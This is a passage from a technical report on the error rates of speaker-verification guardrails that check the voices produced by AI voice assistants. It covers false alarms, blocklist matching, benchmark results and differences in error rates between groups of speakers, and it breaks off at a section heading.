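OpenAI's precision of 0.96 and recall of 1.0 for GPT-4o can illustrate how much the rarity of violations matters. For this example, we assume that half of the test clips were violations (OpenAI has not published the share) and that the guardrail makes one decision per conversation.

At this precision, the guardrail raises about 42 false alarms for every 1,000 violations it catches, as calculated earlier. Here those false alarms come from 1,000 permitted clips, so the false alarm rate is about 4.2%.

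Now suppose only one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation. The guardrail catches it, but it also raises false alarms in about 417 of the other 9,999 conversations. Precision falls from 96% to 1 in 418, or about 0.24%, although the classifier has not changed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of violations. If only a tenth of the test clips were violations, the same precision would imply a false alarm rate of about 0.46%, and precision in live use would be about 2%. If nine-tenths were violations, the false alarm rate would be 37.5%, and the product would be nearly unusable. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI shipped the product, but the published figures do not rule it out.

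Better verifiers reduce the problem but do not remove it. With both error rates at 0.12%, the guardrail would still raise about 12 false alarms for each real violation. It would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant generate the sentence again. It is harder to justify if each alarm ends the call or suspends an account, because this would happen to 12 innocent users for every real violation.

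### Illustration 2: checking one conversation many times

A guardrail on live speech makes many decisions in each conversation. In this illustration, the guardrail checks 100 windows of audio, each clean window has an independent 0.12% chance of a false alarm, and a single alarm stops the conversation. The 100 windows take about five minutes at one decision every three seconds, the rate of the HyVox chip design.

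The chance that a clean conversation gets through is 0.9988 to the power of 100, or about 0.887, so the guardrail stops about 11% of clean conversations. At ECAPA-TDNN's error rate of 0.87%, it would stop about 58%. To stop fewer than 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per window. The assumption of 0.12% per window is optimistic, because a short window contains less speech than most VoxCeleb clips, which average about eight seconds.

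Real windows share a voice, a reference recording and often a speaking style, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. The average number of false alarms stays at 0.12 per conversation, but the alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, all 100 windows fail together or not at all, and the guardrail stops only 0.12% of clean conversations. The true figure probably lies between 0.12% and 11%, and the operator can find it only by testing whole conversations.

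The same correlation makes repeated checks less useful for catching violations. If each window in a wrong voice had a 5% chance of passing and the windows were independent, only one violation in 400 would pass two checks in a row. But a wrong voice that passes because it closely resembles the approved one may pass every check in the conversation.

Pooling evidence over time can reduce both kinds of error. Instead of acting on a single low score, the guardrail averages the scores or the embeddings of several windows and makes one decision. If the scores of individual windows vary with a standard deviation of σ, and any two windows have a correlation of ρ, the average of k windows has a standard deviation of:

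σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging 100 independent windows (ρ = 0) reduces the random variation to a tenth of its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 71%, and no amount of extra audio would reduce it much further. Averaging smooths out a cough or an oddly pronounced word, but it can't correct for a reference recording that makes every window score too low.

Pooling also makes the guardrail slower to react, so a longer average is better at catching slow drift than sudden switches in voice. If nine windows in the right voice score 0.8 and one in a wrong voice scores 0.3, the average is 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. A guardrail that relied only on this average would miss a brief outburst in the user's voice, such as the one OpenAI recorded in GPT-4o.

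How a system pools audio matters too. Nagrani and colleagues' network picked the right speaker out of 1,251 in 80.5% of cases when it processed each whole clip at once. A version that averaged its results over three-second pieces managed 72.4%, although part of the difference came from other changes to the network. More reference audio may help less than operators expect. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that some systems did better with three 10-second reference recordings than with three 60-second ones.

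### Illustration 3: comparing one voice with a long list

A blocklist check compares a voice with every protected voice on a list, and each comparison can produce a false match. If the list has 1,000 voices, each comparison has a false match rate of 0.1%, and errors are independent, a voice that belongs to no one on the list has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, of avoiding a false match. The guardrail would therefore wrongly flag about 63% of such voices.

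With 100 protected voices, the guardrail would flag about 10%. To flag no more than 1% with the full list, the operator would need a false match rate of about 0.001% per comparison, or one in 100,000. That requires a much higher threshold, which lets through more imitations of the people on the list. Even at a false match rate of 0.1%, which is 100 times higher, ECAPA-TDNN fails to recognise 5.1% of same-speaker pairs.

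Researchers call this task multitarget detection. *Analysis of multitarget detection for speaker and language recognition* (2004) describes a bank of detectors that must decide whether a voice belongs to anyone on a list and, if so, to whom. Enforcing a blocklist is easier because it requires only the first decision. If the verifier mistakes one protected singer for another, the guardrail still blocks the clip.

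As with repeated windows, correlated errors reduce the share of innocent voices that the guardrail flags. Many protected voices resemble one another, so a person who sounds like one famous baritone may match several. The average is still one false match per innocent voice, but some people account for many matches and others for none. If false matches always came in groups of five, the guardrail would flag about 18% of innocent voices instead of 63%. This is better overall but worse for the people it flags, because the guardrail may block them every time they use the service.

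In *Voice Biometrics Security*, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) estimated how likely a verifier is to accept the most similar of many impostors, whereas standard tests use randomly chosen ones. Their statistical model gave each pair of speakers its own false match rate, because some pairs are much easier to confuse than others. They fitted it to scores from 7,365 VoxCeleb speakers and then simulated larger populations. With 100,000 simulated impostors per target, the chance of accepting the closest one was as high as 98%.

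Their verifiers used i-vectors and x-vectors, so a modern model should do better at any given list size. But the increase with list size would remain, and testing against one random impostor at a time would not reveal it. To estimate how often a blocklist flags innocent people, an operator has to run permitted voices against the whole list and count how many it flags.

### Illustration 4: no misses in a limited test

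A perfect score, such as OpenAI's recall of 1.0, means little without the number of test clips. If a test contains n independent violations, each with the same chance p of getting past the guardrail, the chance of catching them all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the miss rate of approximately 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Violations tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
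|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% |

To support a claim that its guardrail misses no more than 0.12% of violations, a company would therefore need to test it on about 2,500 independent violations and find no misses.

Similarly, Ahmed and Imtiaz note that the smallest false match rate a test can measure is roughly one divided by the number of different-speaker pairs. The list of 1,000 protected voices requires a false match rate of one in 100,000. A company with 10,000 different-speaker pairs can't distinguish that rate from one several times higher.

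Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. A company can easily generate 10,000 clips, but if they come from ten voices, they mostly show how the guardrail handles those ten. Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge this weakness in their uncertainty ranges, which treat each pair as independent even though the same 40 speakers recur. Sadjadi and colleagues avoided much of the problem by resampling speakers along with all their test recordings. Their audio test included almost six million comparisons between different speakers but only 182 people.

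In the worst case, whether the guardrail catches a voice depends entirely on whose voice it is. Even if it caught all 40 speakers in a test, its true miss rate could then plausibly be as high as about 7%, however many clips each speaker had recorded. A company could lower that figure only by testing more speakers.

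## How much do errors rise outside the standard test?

Verifiers make far more errors on other kinds of speech than on VoxCeleb. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 publicly available verifiers in 11 kinds of conditions. Even the best, W2V-BERT2, had an average equal error rate (EER) of 9.96%, while a model of the same type reached 0.12% on the standard test.

### Eleven harder conditions

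The benchmark contains 9.15 million pairs of recordings from 16 public collections. Shangguan and colleagues divided them into 26 trial sets (fixed lists of pairs) and sorted these into 11 scenario groups. Some groups cover differences in how a person speaks, such as language, accent, speaking style or genre (an interview in one clip and a song in the other). Others cover differences in the recording, such as a different microphone, more distance, noise, a second speaker talking over the first, or a gap of years between recordings. One group contains very short clips, and another contains ordinary media speech, including the VoxCeleb lists. Each group has equal weight in the average, however many pairs it contains.

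ReDimNet2 came second with an average EER of 10.53%. The three versions of ECAPA-TDNN, the common default, averaged between 13.55% and 14.31%, and the older x-vector averaged 23.35%.

Changes of genre caused the most errors. Even the strongest systems had EERs of about 26% to 27% on genre changes, and about 20% to 22% on accent and dialect. The next four groups (different devices, short clips, overlapping speakers and distance) had average EERs between 15.5% and 17.6% across all 18 systems.

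The genre result probably reflects a mismatch with the training data as well as the change of genre. All of its pairs come from CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese celebrity recordings, and most of the strongest systems were trained on VoxCeleb. Shangguan and colleagues tested two versions of a verifier called CAM++. The one trained on VoxCeleb had an EER of 29.6% on changes of genre, and the one trained on Chinese speech had 16.9%. On noisy and echoing recordings, the VoxCeleb version was much better, with 6.5% against 23.5%. An operator would learn little from their overall averages, 13.42% and 15.17%, about which one suited the product.

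Error rates rose sharply even on ordinary media speech when it came from a different collection. The 14 verifiers with VoxCeleb in their training data had a mean EER of 2.24% on the VoxCeleb lists and 16.09% on CN-Celeb. Unfamiliar data doesn't fully explain the increase, because a verifier trained on CN-Celeb still had an EER of 7.47% on CN-Celeb's own list.

These figures are for verifiers used almost as downloaded. Shangguan and colleagues compared embeddings by cosine similarity. They did not use calibration, tuning to each condition or score normalisation, which adjusts a score according to how closely the same recordings match a set of other speakers. A company would probably use some of these steps. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, measured how much such steps helped one verifier on telephone and video recordings.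 Its EER fell from 7.57% with plain cosine scores to 4.97% with a trained classifier, several corrections to the embeddings and separate calibration for each type of audio. Score normalisation made the results worse. A well-tuned system should therefore make fewer errors than the verifiers in OpenSVBench, but an improvement of this size would close only a small part of the gap between 9.96% and 0.12%.

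OpenSVBench also consists of human speech, so its error rates do not transfer directly to generated speech, which has no distant microphone or noisy room unless the generator imitates one. But a generator may change a voice in ways that people don't, and none of these trial sets test how a verifier handles that.

### Half a second of speech is too little

On short VoxCeleb clips, the mean EER over the 18 systems fell from 31.2% at half a second to 4.7% at three seconds. On the more difficult speech in CN-Celeb, it fell from 36.1% to 15.6%, so three seconds of speech can still leave a lot of errors.

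A guardrail on live speech is therefore less accurate the earlier it decides. With the VoxCeleb error rates and the EER threshold, an allowlist check that decided after half a second would block 31% of clips in the approved voice and let through 31% of clips in other voices. After three seconds, both rates would be 4.7%, but the user would either hear about seven or eight words unchecked, at an ordinary speaking pace, or have to wait for them.

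A generator that works faster than playback makes this easier. At three times playback speed, it has three seconds of audio ready after one second, and the guardrail can check all of it before the user hears the first word. The guardrail can also stop the audio early if the score is extremely low, and otherwise wait for more speech. This should catch a switch to a very different voice quickly, though the first few words in a similar voice would get through.

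Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, studied the same trade-off in automated phone agents, which need to recognise the caller and ignore a television or a colleague in the background. Gautam took 400 customer calls, enrolled each caller from the first 15 seconds and inserted quieter speech from another real person into later silences. On clips of less than a second, the four best verifiers had EERs between 28.7% and 29.8%. On live calls, the best had 30.6%, and cutting the clips to 0.7 seconds added roughly one or two percentage points for most of the verifiers. Phone audio is harder to verify than the clean output of a generator, but these results are close to the VoxCeleb figure for half a second.

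ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 29.8% on the constructed calls and 51.3% on live ones, slightly worse than guessing. Gautam attributes the increase to phone-line and compression effects. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the constructed calls were also made from real phone recordings, and a technical fault could produce the same result. Either way, an operator who had relied on the constructed calls would have deployed a check that did not work on live ones.

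Gautam also found that removing background noise before verification usually made it less accurate. One noise remover, DeepFilterNet, raised the EER of the four best verifiers by 2.0 to 4.9 points, possibly because it smooths away details that distinguish voices. This could affect consent checks if a customer removes noise from a recording before uploading it.

### Emotion and whispering

An expressive assistant may have to sound frightened in a story or whisper at bedtime, while its reference recording is calm. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measured how emotion affects verification errors, using acted speech. The mean EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral. It rose to 25.6% when the reference was neutral and the test recording was fearful, and was 19.1% when both were fearful. Adding fearful speech to the reference material might therefore recover some of the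 lost accuracy, but probably not all of it.

These averages overstate the errors of a dedicated verifier because five of the 12 models they cover were general speech encoders, never trained to tell speakers apart. In another experiment in the paper, which combined emotion with noise, the mean EER works out at about 5% for the seven speaker-trained models and 39% for the other five. The threefold rise from neutral to fearful speech is more informative than the 25.6% figure, though it also comes from averaging both kinds of model.

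Kamel and colleagues also tested whether the effects of two conditions add up. For the speaker-trained models, the error under emotion and noise together was on average within one percentage point of the sum of the separate effects, but individual results ranged from 5.9 points below that sum to 13.9 points above it. An operator who tests emotional speech and noisy speech separately could therefore misjudge the error when they occur together.

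Whispering stops the vocal cords vibrating, which removes much of what makes a voice recognisable. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports that comparing normal with whispered speech was the hardest of its tests. When both recordings were of normal speech, a same-speaker pair scored higher than a different-speaker pair 99.99% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, reports that older systems had similar problems with whispering, shouting, and differences between reading aloud, conversation and talking to a pet.

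Changes in speaking style do not always raise errors as much. The OpenSVBench group that combines emotional speech, whispering and the louder speech people use in noisy places was not among the six hardest, so its mean EER was below about 15.5%. The error rate on whispering alone could still be high, because the mean covers all these styles.

### A change of language

An assistant that speaks several languages may have a reference recording in one language and answer in another. The TidyVoice 2026 challenge tested this with recordings of people reading aloud. The organisers' own verifier had very different error rates depending on which pairs of recordings shared a language. It did best when the same-speaker pairs shared a language and the different-speaker pairs did not, and worst when this was reversed. Farhadipour and colleagues concluded that the verifier was using language as a clue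 to identity.

An allowlist check with this weakness would sometimes reject the approved voice and accept a wrong one. If the reference is in English, the approved voice scores lower when the assistant answers in Turkish, and a wrong voice speaking English scores higher than it should.

In the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, 42 teams developed speaker verification systems on 40 languages. The final test had 2,200 speakers and two lists of pairs of recordings, one that included some of those languages and one that used only 38 new ones. According to the official results, the best equal error rates were 1.39% on the first list and 1.95% on the second. Teams in the middle of the ranking had about 5.7% on the first list.

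Two of the teams have described their systems in detail. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapted version of w2v-BERT 2.0 trained to ignore language. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) uses the organisers' verifier but removes the parts of its embeddings that changed most when one person switched languages.

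| System | EER in development | EER on first final list | EER on new languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' verifier | 3.07% | 9.06% | 11.60% |
| Hosseini-Kivanani | 2.18% | 8.40% | 12.15% |
| Li, Miao and colleagues | 0.89% | 2.46% | 4.45% |
| Best team | not published | 1.39% | 1.95% |

All three systems with published development results made at least 2.7 times as many errors in the final test as in development. Hosseini-Kivanani attributes the increase to language mismatch rather than overfitting. Hosseini-Kivanani's system may have overfitted somewhat, because it used the development recordings both to find the language-related parts of the embeddings and to decide how many to remove. But the EER of the organisers' verifier also tripled, so most of the increase probably came from the new material.

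The winning results show that a change of language doesn't have to be a serious problem for a verifier built to handle it. For a preset voice, the operator can also generate a reference in every language the assistant speaks. Getting those references is harder for a blocklist check, because a protected celebrity may have recordings in only one language, while a clone can speak many.

### Telephone audio

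NIST's 2024 evaluation compared telephone calls with sound from videos, in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Several teams have since published their results, which show that VoxCeleb scores predict little about performance on these recordings. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) tested a public verifier whose EER was 0.76% on the standard VoxCeleb list and 8.06% on the NIST recordings. ReDimNet, a design that had set records on VoxCeleb, had an EER of 14.33% when the team trained it on telephone speech, compared with 10.41% for an older type of network.

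Combining several verifiers helped. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) reports an error rate of 3.60% with five systems and unrestricted training data, and 5.96% with only the data NIST allowed in its restricted track. *CL-UZH Submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports higher error rates: 20.11% with an x-vector system and 8.47% with a newer network.

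Comparing a phone call with a video raised errors more than comparing recordings in two languages. In an improved version of Villalba and colleagues' unrestricted system, the EER was 2.98% when both recordings came from the same type of source and 3.77% when they did not. The detection cost was 46% higher for mixed sources and about 12% higher for mixed languages. Adding thousands of speakers from online video to the training data reduced errors in both cases but left the gap almost unchanged.

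A guardrail can avoid part of this problem by checking the generated audio before it enters a phone line. Recording conditions are harder to control in a consent check, since the customer may record the consent statement on a phone and the voice sample in a studio. They are also hard to control in a blocklist check if the only reference recordings of a protected person are old interviews or calls.

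### A deployed check needs its threshold in advance

The EERs in these tests understate the errors of a deployed guardrail, because researchers choose the threshold after seeing the correct labels. Shangguan and colleagues did this separately for each of the 26 trial sets, so their average of 9.96% describes a system with the ideal threshold for each condition, such as whispering or a distant microphone. A real guardrail would usually have one threshold for all of them. If whispering lowers the scores of the approved voice, the guardrail will block more answers in that voice, even if a lower threshold would have separated the voices well.

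The best threshold can shift even when only the length of the clips changes. For the most accurate verifier in Gautam's live test, the best threshold was 0.334 on clips of up to about a second and 0.311 when the clips were cut to 0.7 seconds. The shift is small, but clip length would vary in every conversation a guardrail checks.

Villalba and colleagues' results show how badly a threshold set in advance can fail. One of their systems had a detection cost of about 0.38 with the best threshold chosen afterwards. When they calibrated it on held-out recordings from the development set, the actual detection cost was 0.395. With the same embedding model but calibration on recordings the system had already been adapted to, it was 1.04, slightly worse than rejecting every pair.

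Human voices also change over time. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) compares each person's earliest recording with later ones. With a recent verifier, ReDimNet2, the EER rose from 3.34% within a day to 6.35% after a year or slightly longer. With ECAPA-TDNN, it rose from 9.71% to 14.09%. Each EER uses a threshold chosen afterwards for that period, so these figures don't include the extra errors from keeping an old threshold. Ageing matters when the guardrail protects a real person, because a clone may copy how they sound now or how they sounded 20 years ago. A synthetic preset voice doesn't age, although an update to the generator could change it.

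### Preset voices should be easier to check

An operator with a few preset voices could fairly object that most of these tests are harder than its own task, because its guardrail gets clean audio straight from the generator. The operator can produce as much reference speech as it wants, in any language or style, and can choose preset voices that sound very different. It can also set the threshold using output from the same generator.

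Some evidence supports each part of this argument. In the whispering study, verification was almost perfect when both recordings were normal speech. Villalba and colleagues found fewer errors when both recordings came from the same type of source, and Cumani and colleagues improved accuracy by calibrating separately for each combination of sources. Generated speech can also be very consistent, as it was for answers to typed questions in the Qwen3-Omni test. OpenAI's results for GPT-4o come closest to a direct test, though some details are missing.

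The results from Greenberg and colleagues mentioned earlier make the benefit of ample reference speech less certain. Adding more recordings of calm speech may help little if the errors occur when the assistant whispers or shouts, so the variety of the reference material probably matters more than its length. More reference speech also can't help when the clip being checked lasts only half a second.

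A test on generated speech in the preset voices would settle the question if it covered every style and language the product offers, used similar-sounding voices as the violations, and applied a single threshold fixed beforehand.

A blocklist check has few of these advantages. The operator can't choose how protected people sound, may have only old or noisy recordings of them, and has to recognise imitations in styles and languages that those recordings don't include. The error rates measured when genre, language or recording source changes are therefore a more realistic guide than the VoxCeleb figures.

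## Do the errors fall evenly on different groups of speakers?

Tests on human speech have repeatedly found that errors fall unevenly on different groups of speakers. In one test, the false match rate for Indian women was about 13 times that for US men. But the worst-affected groups differ between tests, and many groups contain only a few people. No published study appears to measure group differences for a guardrail on generated speech.

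### How one threshold can favour one group

Suppose a verifier gives slightly higher match scores to pairs of voices from group B than to pairs from group A, whether or not the two voices belong to the same speaker. An operator tests it on 1,000 same-speaker pairs and 1,000 different-speaker pairs from each group, using the same threshold for both groups.

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
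| Group A | 5 (0.5%) | 35 (3.5%) |
| Group B | 35 (3.5%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Both groups | 40 (2%) | 40 (2%) |

The pooled equal error rate (EER) is 2%, but this does not reflect the error rates for either group. The verifier fails to recognise people in group A seven times as often as people in group B, and it confuses people in group B with one another seven times as often as people in group A.

A separate EER for each group would also hide the problem, because each is measured at a threshold set for that group. If the two groups' scores follow normal distributions that differ only by a constant shift, both groups in this example have an EER of about 1.4%.

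Pooling men and women can also make a test too easy. Most verifiers tell them apart well, so the test contains many easy different-speaker pairs. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* (2023), a study of recordings from Alzheimer's disease trials, reports a lower EER on the full set of speakers than on the men or the women alone.

With these error rates, a blocklist check would more often miss clones of celebrities in group A, and would more often block ordinary customers in group B who sound like a protected person. A consent check would more often reject people in group A who are using their own voices, and would more often let people in group B clone each other's voices without permission.

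An allowlist check on a preset voice is different because it checks the product's own voice, so its errors affect whoever is talking to the product. For example, OpenAI warns that GPT-4o may cut off too many conversations outside English.

### Putting a number on fairness

Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, compared three ways to summarise such gaps, and preferred one called GARBE (the Gini aggregation rate for biometric equitability). It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and a mean error rate of x̄, the coefficient is:

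G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × x̄)

The double sum adds up the differences between every pair of groups. The result is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. GARBE combines the coefficient for false matches with the one for false non-matches:

GARBE = α × G(false match) + (1 − α) × G(false non-match)

The operator chooses α, between 0 and 1, according to which error matters more. With only two groups, G is the difference between their error rates divided by the sum of those rates. In the example above, that is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75, for both kinds of error, so GARBE is 0.75 whatever the value of α.

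The fairness discrepancy rate, another of the three measures, subtracts the largest gaps between groups from 1. The same example would score 0.97, where 1 is perfectly fair, because a gap of three percentage points is small in absolute terms. The inequity rate divides the highest error rate by the lowest, so it can't be calculated if any group has no errors. At a strict threshold, Chouchane and colleagues could calculate it for only one of their five verifiers.

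GARBE ignores the overall level of error. Rates of 0.005% and 0.035% would also give 0.75, though few people in either group would ever notice a mistake. GARBE is most useful alongside the error rates.

### Gender and nationality

In a 2013 evaluation described in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022), all 12 systems did worse for women than for men, with an error rate 49% higher on average. Researchers at the time attributed the gap to a training set with twice as many men as women and did not look further.

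Hutiri and Ding then tested two public neural verifiers on the hard VoxCeleb1 list, in which both speakers in a pair share a gender and nationality. The list has about 551,000 pairs from 1,190 speakers. They set one threshold, at the lowest detection cost for everyone together, and compared 18 groups. These are six of them:

| Group | Speakers | False match rate (US men = 1) | False non-match rate (US men = 1) | Detection cost (overall = 1) |
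|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| US women | 368 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| UK men | 127 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| UK women | 88 | 7.9 | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| Indian men | 15 | 6.7 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Indian women | 11 | 13.0 | 1.25 | 2.58 |

The error ratios in Hutiri and Ding must be relative to US men, not to the average as labelled, because US men have a ratio of exactly 1 for both errors and most other groups have more false matches. The published costs imply false match rates of roughly 0.1% for US men and 1.4% for Indian women.

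The verifier confused British women with one another far more often than it did US men, but it also recognised the British women more reliably, so a higher threshold would suit them better. It made more errors of both kinds on Indian women than on US men. A different threshold could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but could not bring both down to the level of US men. The test included only 11 Indian women, so the size of this gap is very uncertain.

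Chouchane and colleagues used balanced groups, with eight speakers from each of nine countries and the same number of pairs for each country. One of their verifiers had a pooled EER of 1.88%. At the threshold that gave this EER, the Indian speakers had a false match rate of 6.11% and a false non-match rate of zero, while the German speakers had rates of 2.31% and 6.34%. A blocklist that used this verifier would wrongly block Indian customers more often and protect German celebrities less well. However, eight speakers are too few to represent a country, and one unusual voice could account for much of a group's error rate.

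Nationality is also a poor stand-in for accent or language. VoxCeleb's nationality labels come from the citizenship listed on Wikipedia, and Hutiri and Ding point out that people with the same citizenship may have very different accents.

### Age, ethnicity and speech disorders

A more recent benchmark, *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025), covers more kinds of group. It tests six models under noise, compression, changes of language, spoofing and other conditions. Its demographic tests use EARS, a collection of studio-quality recordings, and Common Voice, a large collection from volunteers. The researchers divided the speakers by gender, then by age or ethnicity, and calculated an EER within each subgroup. The table shows some results for two dedicated verifiers.

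| Collection and group | Speakers | ECAPA-TDNN EER | ReDimNet EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS: women | 59 | 3.72% | 1.50% |
| EARS: men | 43 | 4.41% | 1.79% |
| EARS: white women | 40 | 3.90% | 1.44% |
| EARS: Black women | 13 | 5.18% | 2.34% |
| EARS: white men | 31 | 4.87% | 1.94% |
| EARS: Black men | 5 | 3.10% | 1.47% |
| Common Voice: teenage girls | 112 | 14.08% | 13.82% |
| Common Voice: teenage boys | 112 | 5.02% | 4.53% |
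| Common Voice: women in their twenties | 582 | 5.41% | 3.67% |
| Common Voice: men in their twenties | 582 | 8.16% | 6.62% |
| Common Voice: women in their sixties | 49 | 11.11% | 5.60% |
| Common Voice: men in their sixties | 57 | 4.15% | 1.66% |

In EARS, all six models had a higher EER for men, the reverse of the older finding, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Common Voice, whether men or women have the higher error rate depends on age. In Baali and colleagues' tables, men in their sixties had about half the ECAPA-TDNN error rate of men in their twenties, and teenage girls had the worst results. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that speakers over 60 consistently do worse than younger ones.

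All six models had a higher EER for Black women than for white women, while five of the six had a lower one for Black men than for white men. The result for women was highly significant in a test that compared the EERs of five models. As Baali and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of test measures whether a difference is consistent across models. It shows that these 13 Black women were consistently harder to verify, but it is weak evidence about other Black women. EERs for the smallest groups are especially unstable. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 6.59% for Asian women and 0.30% for Asian men, with two speakers in each group.

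Each subgroup's equal error rate (EER) is measured at that subgroup's own threshold, so a group with an ordinary EER could still have many false matches when every group shares one threshold.

Labelling errors may also distort the Common Voice results. Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice* that a speaker in the dataset may have several identity labels or share one with other speakers. If two sisters record under the same label, a verifier that correctly tells them apart is scored as making a false non-match. Shared labels could therefore account for part of the very high rate for teenage girls, if they are more common in that group.

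There is less evidence on speech disorders. Kamel and colleagues report a mean EER of 31.8% on TORGO, a collection of speech from people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the muscles used in speaking. As in their emotion tests, that average includes five general speech encoders, so a dedicated verifier would probably do better. They also warn against comparing the TORGO result with results from other collections, because the disorder is not the only difference between the recordings.

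Shangguan and colleagues report their accent results by scenario rather than by group of speakers, so their benchmark doesn't show which speakers are affected by most of the errors.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Researchers most often blame uneven errors on unbalanced training data. Tabatabaee, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *FT-Boosted SV*, tested this explanation for children, whose speech is rare in verifiers' training data. Fine-tuning x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN models on children's recordings and artificially altered copies of them lowered the EER on both children's speech and classroom audio. The shortage of children's speech in training was therefore at least part of the problem.

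Training data has mostly been suggested, rather than shown, as a cause of the differences by gender and ethnicity. VoxCeleb2, a common training set, is 61% male, which would fit the older results for women. But that imbalance would not explain why all six models in SVeritas did slightly worse for men in EARS.

The design of the test affects the results. Hutiri and Ding ran the same verifier on all three VoxCeleb1 lists and found clearly more errors on the hard one. The standard list gives little information about women, because they make up 38% of its 40 speakers and less than 30% of its recordings. Hutiri and Ding also found that a smaller, faster model widened the gap between men and women from the UK, the US and Ireland, but narrowed it for Norwegians.

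Poor recordings raise everyone's errors, but the evidence that they widen gender gaps is weak. Baali and colleagues used recordings of meetings to compare close microphones with distant ones. ReDimNet's EER was 12.1% for women and 17.3% for men on the close microphones, and about 35% for both on the distant ones. Kamel and colleagues found that noise increased the average gender gap from 0.9 percentage points to between 1.2 and 4.9. But they tested only 555 noisy pairs per gender, compared with 5,000 clean ones, and a smaller sample can produce larger gaps by chance. Which gender did worse also varied by model.

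### Clones of accented speakers score lower

All these group results come from human speech. Baali and colleagues say their benchmark includes synthetic speech with chosen demographic traits, but their demographic tables cover only human recordings. A few studies compare match scores for cloned voices of speakers from different groups, but they don't test a guardrail because they apply no threshold and count no errors.

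The most detailed study is by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*. They took 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with a heavy regional accent, and cloned each voice from about 20 seconds of speech with three commercial systems (ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice). They used five embedding models to compare the clones with recordings of the same people saying the same sentences.

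With all five models, clones of accented speakers were further from the originals on average than clones of standard speakers, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the models. For ECAPA-TDNN, the mean match score between original and clone was 0.58 for standard speakers and 0.51 for accented ones.

Accented speakers' genuine recordings also matched one another less well. When Yang and colleagues subtracted each speaker's ordinary variation between recordings, the difference between the groups disappeared. For ECAPA-TDNN, their figures imply that genuine recordings had a mean match score of 0.66 for standard speakers and 0.58 for accented speakers. The cloning systems therefore may not have copied accented voices any worse than standard ones, as far as the embeddings can measure.

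That adjustment is useful for judging cloning systems, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold doesn't make it. If a blocklist check had a threshold of 0.55, the average clone of a standard speaker would count as a match and the average clone of an accented speaker would not. A consent check would reject more genuine recordings from accented speakers than from standard speakers.

The accent may not be the only reason for the gap. The accented recordings came from a collection of conversations, while the standard ones came from a collection made for speech synthesis. Conversation tends to vary more in pace and tone, which could lower match scores between recordings even without an accent. Testing the same people in both accents would separate the two explanations.

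Yang and colleagues also asked 67 native Mandarin speakers to rate how similar each clone sounded to the original. For AnyVoice and MiniMax, they rated clones of accented speakers as less similar than clones of standard speakers, but there was no reliable difference for ElevenLabs. The listeners also found clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers. This suggests that the cloning systems weakened accents and so made speakers less recognisable. The study excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, who might have noticed other differences.

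A weakened accent matters to the people whose voices are copied. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites a test in which speakers distinguished real recordings of themselves from synthetic ones with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech).

Other studies of clones show that gaps between groups depend on the generator and the embedding model. *RVCBench* (2026) reports mean match scores of 0.27 for women and 0.19 for men with the generator StyleTTS2, but 0.43 for both with FishSpeech. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) compares clones of queer and transgender speakers with clones of other people. For one generator, ZONOS, the embedding model ECAPA-TDNN gave the queer and transgender group significantly higher scores, TitaNet gave it significantly lower scores, and ReDimNet showed no significant difference. Replacing either the generator or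 the verifier could therefore change which group fares worse, so an operator would need to test the new combination.

### Reducing the gaps has costs

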